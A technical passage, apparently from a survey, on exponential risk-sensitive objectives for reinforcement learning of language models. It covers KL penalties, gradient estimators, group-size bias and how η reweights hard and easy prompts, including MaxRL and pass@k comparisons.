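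|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 6.9% | 17% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 88% | 75% |

Without the divergence penalty, every entry would be 100%. With it, a gain in pass rate improves the objective only if it increases the reward term by more than the penalty, and η determines how much the reward term increases. At η = 2, this increase is largest when correct responses are rare. As they become common, Z grows and further gains add less, so the prompt that starts at 50% ends with a lower pass rate than it would under expected reward.

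### A KL penalty inside the exponent

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe a common way to implement the penalty, which is to fold it into the reward. Each response then earns r − β·log(π/π_ref). A developer who exponentiates this adjusted reward gets a different objective:

(1/η)·log E_π[ exp( η·(r − β·log(π/π_ref)) ) ]

For every η below 1/β, including every negative η, the best policy is again π_ref·exp(r/β), normalised. This is also the optimum for penalised expected reward, so it doesn't depend on η. The reason is that, under this policy, the adjusted reward is β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)] for every response, which leaves no variation for η to affect.

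A constant reward does not by itself make a policy optimal. The rest of the argument comes from rewriting the objective as

β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)] + (1/η)·log Σ π(y)^(1−βη)·π*(y)^(βη)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is −β times the Rényi divergence of order 1 − βη between π and π*. KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1. As long as the order is positive, the divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

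Ito and Kashima prove the corresponding result for multi-step control problems, provided the system is deterministic. They minimise costs with β = 1, so their condition that the risk parameter exceed −1 is the condition η < 1/β with the sign reversed. They note that the result is not obvious, because the regularised policy is stochastic even though the system is deterministic.

At η = 1/β, the power of π(y) in the sum is zero, so the objective has the same value for every policy that gives each response some probability, and its gradient is zero. Above 1/β, training can raise the objective without limit by making some response, good or bad, ever less likely. This happens because the adjusted reward of a response grows as the response becomes rarer, and the exponential of that reward grows faster than the probability falls. The boundary is at η = 2 for β = 0.5, and at η = 25 for the β = 0.04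 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

Below the boundary, η can still affect the result if the network cannot represent π* or training does not reach it. The order of the divergence then determines which errors are penalized most. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026), which covers both signs of η, describes this as a trade-off between avoiding what is improbable under the target and covering everything that is probable under it.

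Ito and Kashima trained controllers with different risk parameters on a simulated pendulum of length 1.0, then tested them on lengths of 1.25 and 1.5. At the original length, performance varied little with the risk parameter, but on the longer pendulums the more risk-averse controllers lost less performance. The simulated pendulum moves deterministically, so in theory the same controller is best for every risk parameter. The difference probably came from imperfect training, or from chance, since they tested one controller for each setting.

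### How KL-regularised expected reward differs

Substituting π* into the penalised expected reward gives an identity that is easy to mistake for the exponential objective:

max over π of { E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) } = β·log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

The right-hand side has the form of C(η) with η = 1/β, but the average is under the reference policy. It is therefore the reference policy's certainty equivalent, which training cannot change, and it equals the score that the best policy will get. The exponential objective takes its average under the policy being trained, so its value changes as that policy does.

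Suppose the reference policy is the coin and β = 0.5. The best policy gives good responses 88% of the time, for an average reward of 0.88. Its divergence from the coin is 0.33, and multiplying this by β gives a penalty of 0.16. Subtracting the penalty from the average reward leaves 0.72, which is the coin's C at η = 2.

The two objectives can favour different policies when rewards are random. For example, one response might always earn 0.6 while another earns 0 or 1 with equal chance, with the reference policy equally likely to produce either. Penalised expected reward depends only on each response's average reward, so its optimum favours the steady response at every β, giving it 55% of the probability at β = 0.5. A small β makes exp(r/β) very steep, but it does not make this objective risk-seeking. Unpenalised C at η = 2 instead puts all the probability on the random response.

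### Reweighting at a price

The identity holds for any reference policy, so the policy in training can take that role. Putting π in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β gives a result known as the variational formula of the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For a positive η,

C(η) = max over q of { E_q[r] − KL(q‖π)/η }

and for a negative η,

C(η) = min over q of { E_q[r] + KL(q‖π)/|η| }

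Here q can be any distribution over responses. In both cases the solution is the tilted distribution. (The divergence runs from q to π, the opposite direction from the one in the earlier formula for the gap between C and the mean.)

For a positive η, an imagined optimist shifts the policy's probabilities towards good responses before taking the average reward, then subtracts a penalty for the shift. For a negative η, an opponent shifts them towards bad responses and adds the penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence from the original policy divided by |η|, so a larger |η| makes the same shift less heavily penalised. With the coin at η = 2, the optimist raises the chance of a good response to 0.88, and subtracting the penalty of 0.16 gives 0.72. At η = −2, the opponent lowers the chance to 0.12, and adding the penalty of 0.16 gives 0.28.

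Neither reweighting can shift probability to a response that the policy never gives. If rewards are fixed and the policy gives only the best responses, reweighting them doesn't change the expected reward, so the policy is optimal at every η.

Risk-averse training is therefore a game in which the policy maximises a quantity that an opponent minimises, like the one Jacobson found for linear systems. In risk-seeking training, both players maximise the same quantity, which leads to a simple algorithm.

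### Reinforcement learning as inference

Multiplying the first formula by η gives

K(η) = max over q of { η·E_q[r] − KL(q‖π) }

A developer can raise K by updating q and the policy π in turn. The developer first sets q to the tilted distribution while holding the policy fixed, then holds q fixed and chooses the policy that minimises KL(q‖π), which is equivalent to maximising E_q[log π(y)]. The second step is ordinary supervised training on the policy's own responses, with each response weighted in proportion to exp(ηr). Neither step can lower K if done exactly. For the coin at η = 2, an unrestricted policy goes from 50% good responses to 88% after one round and 98% after two. A single round gives the optimum for penalised expected reward with β = 1/η and the previous policy as the reference. The tilts accumulate over repeated rounds because the reference changes each time.

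This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, connected it to Hinton's earlier learning rule, the relative payoff procedure. They gave conditions under which the rule must increase the average reward, even when a single step changes the parameters a lot. They treated the reward as the probability of a success and made the weights proportional to r rather than exp(ηr), so their method raises log E[r], which ranks policies in the same order as expected reward.

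*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) extended the approach to robots. It also transformed the rewards to make learning converge faster, adapting the transformation during training. Such a transformation can also change which policy the method reaches. If the weights are exp(ηr) with a fixed η, the method increases K, and when rewards are random or the policy is limited, it may end at a different policy from the one with the highest average reward. With several prompts, the objective also depends on how the weights are normalised. Normalising them to sum to one within each prompt gives the averaged form, while normalising them over the whole batch gives the pooled form.

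The alternation does not work for a negative η, because the second step would train the policy to imitate its worst responses. Ito and Kashima make a related criticism of an earlier expectation-maximisation method, which could produce risk-seeking policies but not risk-averse ones.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents the idea for tasks with many steps. Each step has an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether it was "optimal", which is yes with probability exp(r). (Subtracting a constant from the rewards keeps this at or below 1.) The planner assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took. The log-probability that every step is optimal is log E[exp(total reward)], which is K at η = 1. Rescaling the rewards gives other positive values of η.

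A trajectory, the full record of a run, contains both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. In a random environment, conditioning on success therefore makes both good actions and good luck more probable. Levine explains that the resulting agent plans as if it could influence the environment, subject to a penalty, and may accept extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example with two routes to a goal worth 1. The long route always succeeds. The shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. Under the exponential objective, the risk of failure lowers the shortcut's score by at most log 2, about 0.69, however bad the failure is. Suppose that delay reduces the value of the long route to 0.6. At η = 2, the shortcut's certainty equivalent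 (the objective divided by η) is 1 − 0.69/2, about 0.65, so the shortcut ranks higher even though its average reward is −49.5.

Levine's remedy is to let q change the agent's action probabilities but not the environment's transition probabilities. An action's value then depends on the average over what may happen next, which removes the optimism about luck. The objective becomes expected reward plus a bonus for the policy's entropy, or randomness, instead of an exponential. This bonus amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also holds the environment fixed. Its method, which reached a 96.7% success rate on real-world tasks, reweights a robot's candidate action sequences by the exponential of their estimated value and trains the policy towards the result. An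 algorithm with exponential weights is therefore not risk-seeking unless it also reweights outcomes the agent does not control.

For language models, a uniform reference is a poor substitute for the original model. Çağatan and Akgün trained models to summarise posts with either an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a uniform reference, or a KL penalty towards the original model. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, every run with the entropy bonus over-optimised the reward model and failed to beat the starting model, while training with the KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate.

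When a language model writes a single response and a deterministic program scores it, luck cannot distort the inference, because adding a given piece of text to a response always has the same result. A noisy grader, a user's reply or a tool's output introduces luck. In tasks with many such steps, the developer must also decide whether to apply the exponential to the total reward or at each step.

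## Deriving the gradient and estimating it from a group of responses

When a model writes one response to a prompt and gets one reward for it, the gradients of K and C take only a few lines of algebra. Fix the prompt and write Z for E[exp(ηr)], so that K = log Z. As a sum over responses,

Z = Σ π(y)·exp(η·r(y))

Only π(y) depends on the model's parameters. Its gradient is π(y)·∇log π(y), which turns the sum back into an average over the policy's responses:

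∇Z = E[exp(ηr)·∇log π(y)]

The gradient of log Z is ∇Z divided by Z, so

∇K = E[w·∇log π(y)], where w = exp(ηr)/Z

Here w is the exponential weight, which averages 1 over the policy's responses. Since ∇log π(y) averages to zero, subtracting a constant from w leaves the gradient unchanged, and 1 is the natural constant to subtract:

∇K = E[(w − 1)·∇log π(y)]

∇C = E[(1/η)·(w − 1)·∇log π(y)]

A response's advantage is therefore w − 1 under K, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues use, and (w − 1)/η under C, which Jiang and colleagues use. The rest of a policy-gradient program can stay the same.

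Because Z = exp(ηC), the advantage under C is also

A = [exp(η(r − C)) − 1]/η

A is positive exactly when the reward exceeds the certainty equivalent C, whatever the sign of η. Exponential training therefore raises the probability of responses whose reward is above C, whereas ordinary training uses the average reward as the threshold. As η goes to 0, A approaches r − E[r]. When η is positive, A never falls below −1/η but can be very large for a rare good response. When η is negative, A never rises above 1/|η| but can be very negative for a rare bad one.

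The derivation treats the reward as fixed. If a developer includes a KL penalty of weight β in the reward before exponentiating, the reward changes with the policy, and the full gradient of K becomes (1 − βη)·E[w·∇log π(y)]. The factor 1 − βη is zero at η = 1/β, where the objective is flat, and negative above that value. Code that treats the adjusted reward as a constant omits this factor. The omission changes only the step size when η is below 1/β, but makes the update point opposite to the true gradient when η is above it.

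### Four responses at three values of η

Take a group of four responses with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. These are their advantages under C, with the group's own average standing in for Z:

| Reward | η = 0 | η = 2 | η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Group's C | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

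The response that earned 0.5 sits exactly at the mean, so ordinary training gives it zero advantage. As η increases, C rises above 0.5 and its advantage becomes negative. At η = 8, the three lower responses get almost the same advantage. The gap between the advantages of the responses that earned 0.2 and 0.5 shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02, so the update barely distinguishes a poor response from a middling one. A negative η has the opposite effect. At η = −2, C is 0.44, the 0.5 response has a small positive advantage of 0.05, and the worst response has the advantage with the largest magnitude, −0.31.

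Lowering the probability of middling responses can help the best one. Suppose a policy has one parameter per response, as in the 100-action task. It gives 1% probability to a response with reward 1, 90% to one with reward 0.6, and 9% to one with reward 0. The average reward is 0.55, so under expected reward the first two responses have positive advantages, 0.45 and 0.05. But each parameter's update is proportional to its response's probability times its advantage, so the common response's parameter rises ten times as much as the best one's, and the best response's probability falls. At η = 8, the best response has an advantage of 2.55 and the common one −0.02, and the best response's probability rises.

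Jiang and colleagues prove that ordinary training can go wrong like this whenever some reward lies strictly between the best and the worst, and that a large enough η always prevents it. Once η reaches log(1/P_max)/Δ, where P_max is the probability of a best response and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards, only the best responses have positive advantages. The proof uses exact averages, but in practice the sample must also include a best response.

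### The factor 1/η and the learning rate

Under K, which omits the factor 1/η, the best of the four responses has an advantage of 0.94 at η = 2 and 2.76 at η = 8, approaching 3, the group size minus one, as η grows further. Raising η under K therefore also makes the steps larger, until the best response dominates the group. Under C, which includes the factor, the same response's advantage approaches 3/η, which is 0.09 at η = 32. From there, doubling η halves every advantage, much like halving the learning rate. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, once η passes some threshold, each step still raises the probability of the best response, but by less as η grows.

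A constant factor on every gradient has almost no effect under Adam, the optimiser Yuksekgonul and colleagues use, because Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. With a single fixed η, K and C therefore differ mainly in how strongly the reward competes with a KL penalty.

If η varies between prompts, the factor 1/η also changes how much each prompt counts, and no optimiser can undo that change. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) extend TTT-Discover in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* and keep its separate η for each starting solution. They write the objective with the factor 1/η but use w − 1, which is the advantage for K. Their code therefore gives starting solutions with a large η more influence than their stated objective would.

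### The procedure

```
for each prompt:
    sample responses y_1 ... y_N from the current policy, π_old
    score them to get r_1 ... r_N
    m   = maximum of η·r_i over the group
    e_i = exp(η·r_i − m)
    Z   = (e_1 + ... + e_N) / N
    A_i = (e_i/Z − 1) / η        # for K, omit "/ η"
```

for each gradient step on these responses:
    for each token t of each response i:
        ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)
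        g = min( ρ·A_i , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i )
    raise the average of g, minus β·KL(π‖π_ref)
```

In single precision, exp(ηr) overflows when ηr exceeds about 88.7, as it does for a reward of 50 at η = 2. Subtracting m makes the largest e_i exactly 1 for either sign of η and keeps Z between 1/N and 1. Some of the other e_i may round to zero, but their advantages are then −1/η, which is almost exactly right. When η is close to zero, e_i/Z is close to 1, and dividing e_i/Z − 1 by η magnifies the rounding error. Switching to r_i minus the group mean is safer, and that is also the right formula at η = 0.

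Z should be an average over all the responses the policy generated for the prompt. If a developer drops some responses before averaging, such as those that hit the length limit, or reuses responses from another policy, the exponential average estimates a different normaliser, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. The developer can correct this by multiplying each exponential by the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the distribution that supplied the data.

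Clipping, which comes from PPO, matters when training takes several gradient steps on the same responses. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 1 + ε times as likely as it was at sampling, making it more likely no longer raises the clipped objective. The same applies to making a token with a negative advantage less likely once it has fallen to 1 − ε times its sampling probability. Riaz and colleagues use ε = 0.2. On the first step every token's probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the update scales with the advantages, however large they are. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), whose *SoftmaxGRPO* is a variant of GRPO with the advantage w − 1, therefore describe the clipped version as an approximation to the objective. They recommend a larger KL coefficient, a narrower clip range or fewer steps per batch when η is large.

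Some developers also cap the advantage itself. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adapts RS-GRPO to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several rounds, and caps advantages at ±10. The main experiments use groups of 16 and rewards of 0 or 1. At η = 2, the highest value reported, a response that is the only correct one in its group gets an advantage of about 2.1, so the cap cannot have affected those runs.

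The KL penalty can be a separate term, as in the pseudocode, or be subtracted from the advantage, as in TTT-Discover. Subtracting it works because the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref)·∇log π(y), which has the same form as a policy gradient. Riaz and colleagues subtract token by token, using each token's own log-ratio. This avoids a second backward pass through the model but ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

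### Including or leaving out the response itself

In the pseudocode, the average Z includes the response whose weight it sets. Jiang and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues both do it this way. TTT-Discover instead divides each exponential by the average over the other N − 1 responses. If w is a response's weight with itself included, its leave-one-out weight is

(N − 1)·w/(N − w)

At η = 2, leaving the best of the four responses out of the mean of the exponentials raises its advantage under K from 0.94 to 1.82. At η = 8, the same change raises it from 2.76 to 46.8, because the other three exponentials are tiny by comparison.

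When the average includes the response itself, the response's weight can't exceed N, because its exponential is part of the group's total. For a given η, the only limit on leave-one-out weights comes from a small constant that Yuksekgonul and colleagues add to the denominator. Their method also sets η by limiting how unequal the weights in a group can become, which keeps every leave-one-out weight below about 29 in a group of 64. A developer who copies the leave-one-out average but fixes η at a large value loses this second limit.

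What leave-one-out offers in return is the right direction on average. The other responses are independent of y_i, so the expected update is ∇Z times the average of 1/Ẑ, where Ẑ is the leave-one-out average. This equals

∇K · Z·E[1/Ẑ]

For one prompt, the expected update points exactly along the true gradient but is too long, because 1/x is convex and so Z·E[1/Ẑ] is at least 1. This factor differs between prompts, so the sum over a batch can point in a slightly wrong direction.

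When the average includes the response itself, the expected update can differ in direction from the gradient of K, even for a single prompt. Hernandez and colleagues prove that this update approaches the gradient of K as the group grows, provided the rewards are bounded, but in small groups it may not be the gradient of any function. Their example uses a group of two responses and three possible rewards, whose exponentials are 1, 2 and 4. If the expected update were the gradient of some function of the policy's probabilities, two of its cross-derivatives would be equal, but they are −1/15 and 1/15. With only two reward levels, the expected update is exactly the gradient of an objective that depends on the group size.

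The two methods can err in opposite directions. Suppose 1% of responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, with groups of 64 and η = 8. Including the response in the average makes the expected update just under half the size of the true gradient, while leaving it out makes the update about 17 times the true size. About half of all groups contain no correct response. When a group contains exactly one, leave-one-out averages over only the 63 failures and gives the correct response a weight of 2,981, while including it in the average gives it a weight of 63. The true weight is 97.

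### Errors from small groups

A developer who wants to track C during training has to estimate it from samples. The obvious estimate takes the logarithm of the group's average exponential, Ẑ, and divides by η. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, show why this estimate is biased. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log Ẑ over many groups is below K = log Z whenever the reward varies. After dividing by η, the estimate of C is too low on average for a positive η and too high for a negative one, so it is too favourable for a risk-averse developer, who uses a negative η.

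For the coin at η = 2, C is 0.72, but estimates from groups of four average 0.67. With a group of one, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the estimate equals the reward, so it averages 0.5 at every η. An estimate of C from a small group is therefore biased toward expected reward, and estimates from groups of different sizes are not comparable.

Larger samples do not always fix this. Sadana and colleagues simulate an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with mean 2.4. With a risk parameter equivalent to η = −2 on rewards, the correct premium is 3.27. Over 10,000 repetitions, strongly risk-averse insurers significantly underestimate the risk even with 500 observed losses, because samples tend to miss the rare large losses that dominate the exponential average.

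Training needs the gradient of C rather than its value, but estimates of the gradient also suffer when the sample misses rare, high-reward responses. Each weight is a ratio whose numerator and denominator come from the same sample, and an unbiased estimate of Z does not give an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. Yu and colleagues give this warning about their own method. Suppose one response in a thousand earns 1, the rest earn 0, and η = 10. The true weight of the good response is 957. A group of 64 includes a good response only about 6% of the time, and even then the response's estimated weight is at most 64.

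The noise grows very fast with η. If rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then exp(ηr) is lognormal, and its relative variance (the variance divided by the squared mean) is exp(η²σ²) − 1, which depends only on the product ησ.

| ησ | Relative variance of exp(ηr) | Effective share of a large group | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 37% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 54 | 1.8% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 0.01% | 90 |

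Estimating Z with a standard error of 10% requires a number of responses equal to 100 times the relative variance, which is about 170 at ησ = 1, 5,400 at ησ = 2 and 810,000 at ησ = 3. The third column comes from Hernandez and colleagues' formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about as much information. The effective sample size equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the four responses in the first example, it falls from 4 at η = 0 to 3.0 at η = 2 and 1.1 at η = 8.

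The last column gives a less pessimistic measure. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that, in a fairly general setting, roughly exp(KL) samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under another, where KL is the divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. Here the target is the tilted distribution, and for Gaussian rewards the divergence is η²σ²/2. That gives about 7 responses at ησ = 2 and 90 at ησ = 3.

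*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains why the two measures differ. The variance depends on squared weights, so rare, very large weights dominate it, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights and is much less sensitive to them. When the group is comfortably larger than exp(KL), a typical estimate is reasonable, but an occasional group will still give an estimate that is far off. Adding samples beyond that threshold may also reduce the error slowly, because the paper's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

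When rewards are bounded and η is positive, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution is at most log(1/P_max), so exp(KL) is at most 1/P_max, the average number of responses the policy takes to produce one best response. This bound is two responses for the coin and a thousand for the one-in-a-thousand case.

### Identical rewards and standardised rewards

If every response in a group earns the same reward c, every exponential equals exp(ηc), and so does their average. All the weights are then 1 and all the advantages are 0, at every η and with either kind of average, so only a KL penalty can move the policy. Groups with equal rewards are common on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, and raising η leaves their advantages at 0. The true gradient is not zero, but such a group provides no information about it. Jiang and colleagues filter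 out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Riaz and colleagues set the advantages to zero when all the rewards are equal, since their search for η then has no solution.

With a fixed η, the update is nearly zero when the rewards in a group are nearly identical. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that this became a problem late in training, when improvements are small.

Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation before exponentiating would enlarge these differences, but the effective η would then vary between prompts, as it does with right-or-wrong rewards. The rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.255, so η = 2 acts like η = 7.8, close to the η = 8 column of the first table. If another prompt's rewards are 0.47, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.54, the standard deviation is a tenth as large, and η = 2 acts like η = 78. Both groups get identical weights,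 even though the best response beats the next by 0.4 in the first group and by only 0.04 in the second.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation after exponentiating leaves the effective η unchanged, because it multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number and so preserves the responses' relative weights. For a positive η, it also cancels the factor 1/η, so K and C give the same update. It does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

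## Right-or-wrong rewards: how η reweights hard and easy prompts

On many training tasks the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, as when an answer is checked against a key or a program is run against its tests. The exponential objective is then much simpler, because η can only change how much each prompt counts in the update. It cannot favour one correct response to a prompt over another, since both have the same reward.

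### One multiplier per prompt

For a prompt with pass rate p, the exponential average is p·exp(η) + (1 − p), which gives the formula used earlier:

C = (1/η)·log[1 + p·(exp(η) − 1)]

The slope of this curve with respect to p is

c(p) = (exp(η) − 1) / (η·[1 + p·(exp(η) − 1)])

By the chain rule, ∇C = c(p)·∇p. The gradient of expected reward is ∇p, so on a single prompt the two gradients point the same way, and ∇C is c(p) times as long.

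The same factor appears in the advantages. Let p̂ be the fraction of a group's responses that are correct. A correct response has exponential weight exp(η)/[1 + p̂·(exp(η) − 1)]. Subtracting 1 and dividing by η leaves c(p̂)·(1 − p̂), and the same steps for a wrong response leave −c(p̂)·p̂. One formula covers both:

A = c(p̂)·(r − p̂)

The factor r − p̂ is the ordinary mean-centred advantage. Yu and colleagues prove this identity, which is exact for a group of any size if the average includes the response itself. A developer could therefore train C on these tasks by multiplying ordinary advantages by c(p̂), without exponentiating any reward.

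| Pass rate | η = −2 | η = 0 | η = 2 | η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.46 | 1 | 2.28 | 1.99 |
| 1/2 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 15/16 | 2.28 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

At η = 2, hard prompts count for more than they do under expected reward, and easy prompts count for less. At η = −2 the reverse is true, because changing the sign of η has the same effect on the multiplier as swapping p and 1 − p. For positive η, the multiplier of a prompt the model almost never solves is exp(η) times that of one it almost always solves, or 7.4 times at η = 2.

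Increasing η does not increase every multiplier, as Yu and colleagues point out. The multiplier equals 1 at a pass rate of 1/η − 1/(exp(η) − 1), which is 34% at η = 2 and 12% at η = 8. The prompt with pass rate 1/16 has a smaller multiplier at η = 8 than at η = 2, although its weight relative to the easier prompts is larger at η = 8.

η has no effect under the common setting in which a developer divides each group's exponential advantages by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does with ordinary advantages. Because c(p̂) multiplies every advantage in the group, the division cancels it and leaves the original GRPO advantage.

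### Why risk-seeking favours hard prompts

A positive η makes the objective risk-seeking about the responses to one prompt, which also affects the balance between prompts. C always runs from 0 at a pass rate of 0 to 1 at a pass rate of 100%, so an objective that assigns a high value to a low pass rate gains little when a likely success becomes certain. This is why the generalist beat the specialist at η = 2 and lost at η = −2.

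The size of an update depends on ∇p as well as the multiplier, and ∇p tends to be small on hard prompts. In the one-parameter model used earlier, the derivative of p is p·(1 − p), so the multiplier would have to grow like 1/p to offset the decline completely.

### Large η and the log pass rate

A weight of 1/p is what the exponential objective approaches. Multiplying c(p) by η and then dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(η) − 1 gives

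η·c(p) = 1/(p + δ), where δ = 1/(exp(η) − 1)

As η grows, δ goes to 0 and the weight tends to 1/p. Since ∇p/p = ∇log p, η times the gradient of C tends to the gradient of the log pass rate. This is the main step in the proof of Proposition 1 in *CurveRL*. The proposition also covers the limit as η goes to 0, where c(p) tends to 1 and the gradient of C becomes the gradient of expected reward.

The last step is to take the limit inside the average over prompts, which is not always valid. Sun and colleagues assume that almost every prompt has a positive pass rate and that the length of ∇p/p has a finite average. For positive η, 1/(p + δ) is at most 1/p, so each prompt's gradient is at most as long as ∇p/p. The dominated convergence theorem then justifies taking the limit inside the average. Both assumptions hold automatically for a finite training set whose pass rates are all positive.

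The formula also describes what happens before the limit. Integrating 1/(p + δ) shows that, for a positive η,

K = log(p + δ) + constant

Up to a constant, the exponential objective is log(p + δ), where p is the prompt's pass rate and δ = 1/(e^η − 1), which is 0.16 at η = 2 and 0.0003 at η = 8. Prompts with pass rates far above δ get weights roughly proportional to 1/p, while prompts far below δ all get nearly the same weight. The δ also keeps the objective finite on prompts the model never solves, where log p is minus infinity.

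### Maximum likelihood and pass@k

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose MaxRL, which trains directly on log p. They argue that p is the likelihood the model gives to a correct answer, and that supervised learning would maximise its logarithm. In their view, developers use reinforcement learning instead only because they cannot differentiate through the sampled reasoning that comes before the answer. Sun and colleagues reply that the classical case for maximum likelihood assumes data from a fixed population. They say its guarantees do not carry over because the policy generates its own data, which change as it learns.

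MaxRL has a second justification, which does not depend on the first. The logarithm has the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The probability that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is 1 minus pass@k. Therefore

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½·∇pass@2 + ⅓·∇pass@3 + …

Expected reward keeps only the first term. Keeping the first T terms gives ∇p a weight of

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = [1 − (1 − p)^T]/p

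which is 1 at T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

The MaxRL estimator samples N responses per prompt, averages ∇log π(y) over the correct ones, and skips the prompt if there are none. The expected value of ∇log π(y) among correct responses is ∇log p, and a group contains at least one correct response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected update is therefore (1 − (1 − p)^N) ∇log p, which is exactly the gradient of the truncated objective with T = N. Under expected reward, sampling more responses per prompt only reduces noise, whereas under MaxRL it also changes the objective. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same weighting but describes the effect differently, saying that a small group leaves the target for each prompt unchanged but gives less weight to prompts that the model rarely solves.

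In practice, Tajwar and colleagues subtract a baseline, which makes the advantage (r − p̂)/p̂. (Because they still skip groups with no correct response, the truncation level becomes N − 1.) In a group of eight with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of 7 and the others get −1. Exponential training under K at η = 8 gives 6.98 and −1.00. The lowest nonzero pass rate in a group of eight is 1/8, which is far above δ at this η, so raising η further has almost no effect on these groups except through the factor 1/η, if the developer includes it.

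Group size can therefore limit the emphasis on hard prompts more than η does. At η = 8, c(p) is 48 times as large for a prompt with a 1% pass rate as for one with a 50% pass rate. With groups of eight, however, the average update gives the harder prompt only about 3.4 times as much weight, because most of its groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing. Hernandez and colleagues likewise find that their exponential weights approach 1/p only when η and the group size grow together.

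Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet image classification, where log p can be computed exactly and is the usual supervised objective. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched supervised training, while training on expected reward made little progress from low starting pass rates. They then trained a small transformer to solve mazes. RLOO, an expected-reward method whose baseline is the mean reward of the other responses, did worse with 128 samples per maze than MaxRL did with 4. When they trained a 360-million-parameter language model repeatedly on one set of school math problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

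On the larger Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect checker selects the correct response. But MaxRL does not improve single-attempt accuracy in every setup. *Beyond the Mean* trained the same two base models on 7,500 problems, and on the 4B model MaxRL averaged 43.5% accuracy, against 45.0% for GRPO. Increasing MaxRL's group size to 16 did not help.

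### The weights side by side

With right-or-wrong rewards, a response earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If a training objective averages some function of p over prompts, each prompt's weight is the slope of that function at its p. For pass@k, the function is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the weight is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For GRPO with standard-deviation scaling, Davis and Recht derive the weight 1/√(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the reward's standard deviation.

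| Objective | Weight on ∇p | p = 1/16 | p = 1/2 | p = 15/16 | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with scaling | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.13 | 2 | 4.13 | 1 |
| Pass@k, with k = 8 | k(1 − p)^(k−1) | 5.09 | 0.06 | 0.00000003 | 171 million |
| MaxRL | 1/p | 16 | 2 | 1.07 | 15 |
| C at η = 2 | c(p) | 2.28 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 5 |
| C at η = −2 | c(p) | 0.46 | 0.76 | 2.28 | 0.2 |

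Multiplying a whole row by a constant is equivalent to changing the learning rate, so only the relative weights within each row matter. GRPO's U-shaped weight gives nearly solved prompts as much extra weight as nearly hopeless ones. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to the loss of pass@k during training when a dataset contains many easy problems. *DecompRL* (2026) calls an objective explorative if it is a concave function of the pass rate p, so that its weight falls as p rises. MaxRL, pass@k and C with a positive η all qualify, but GRPO's arcsine function is concave only for pass rates below 50%.

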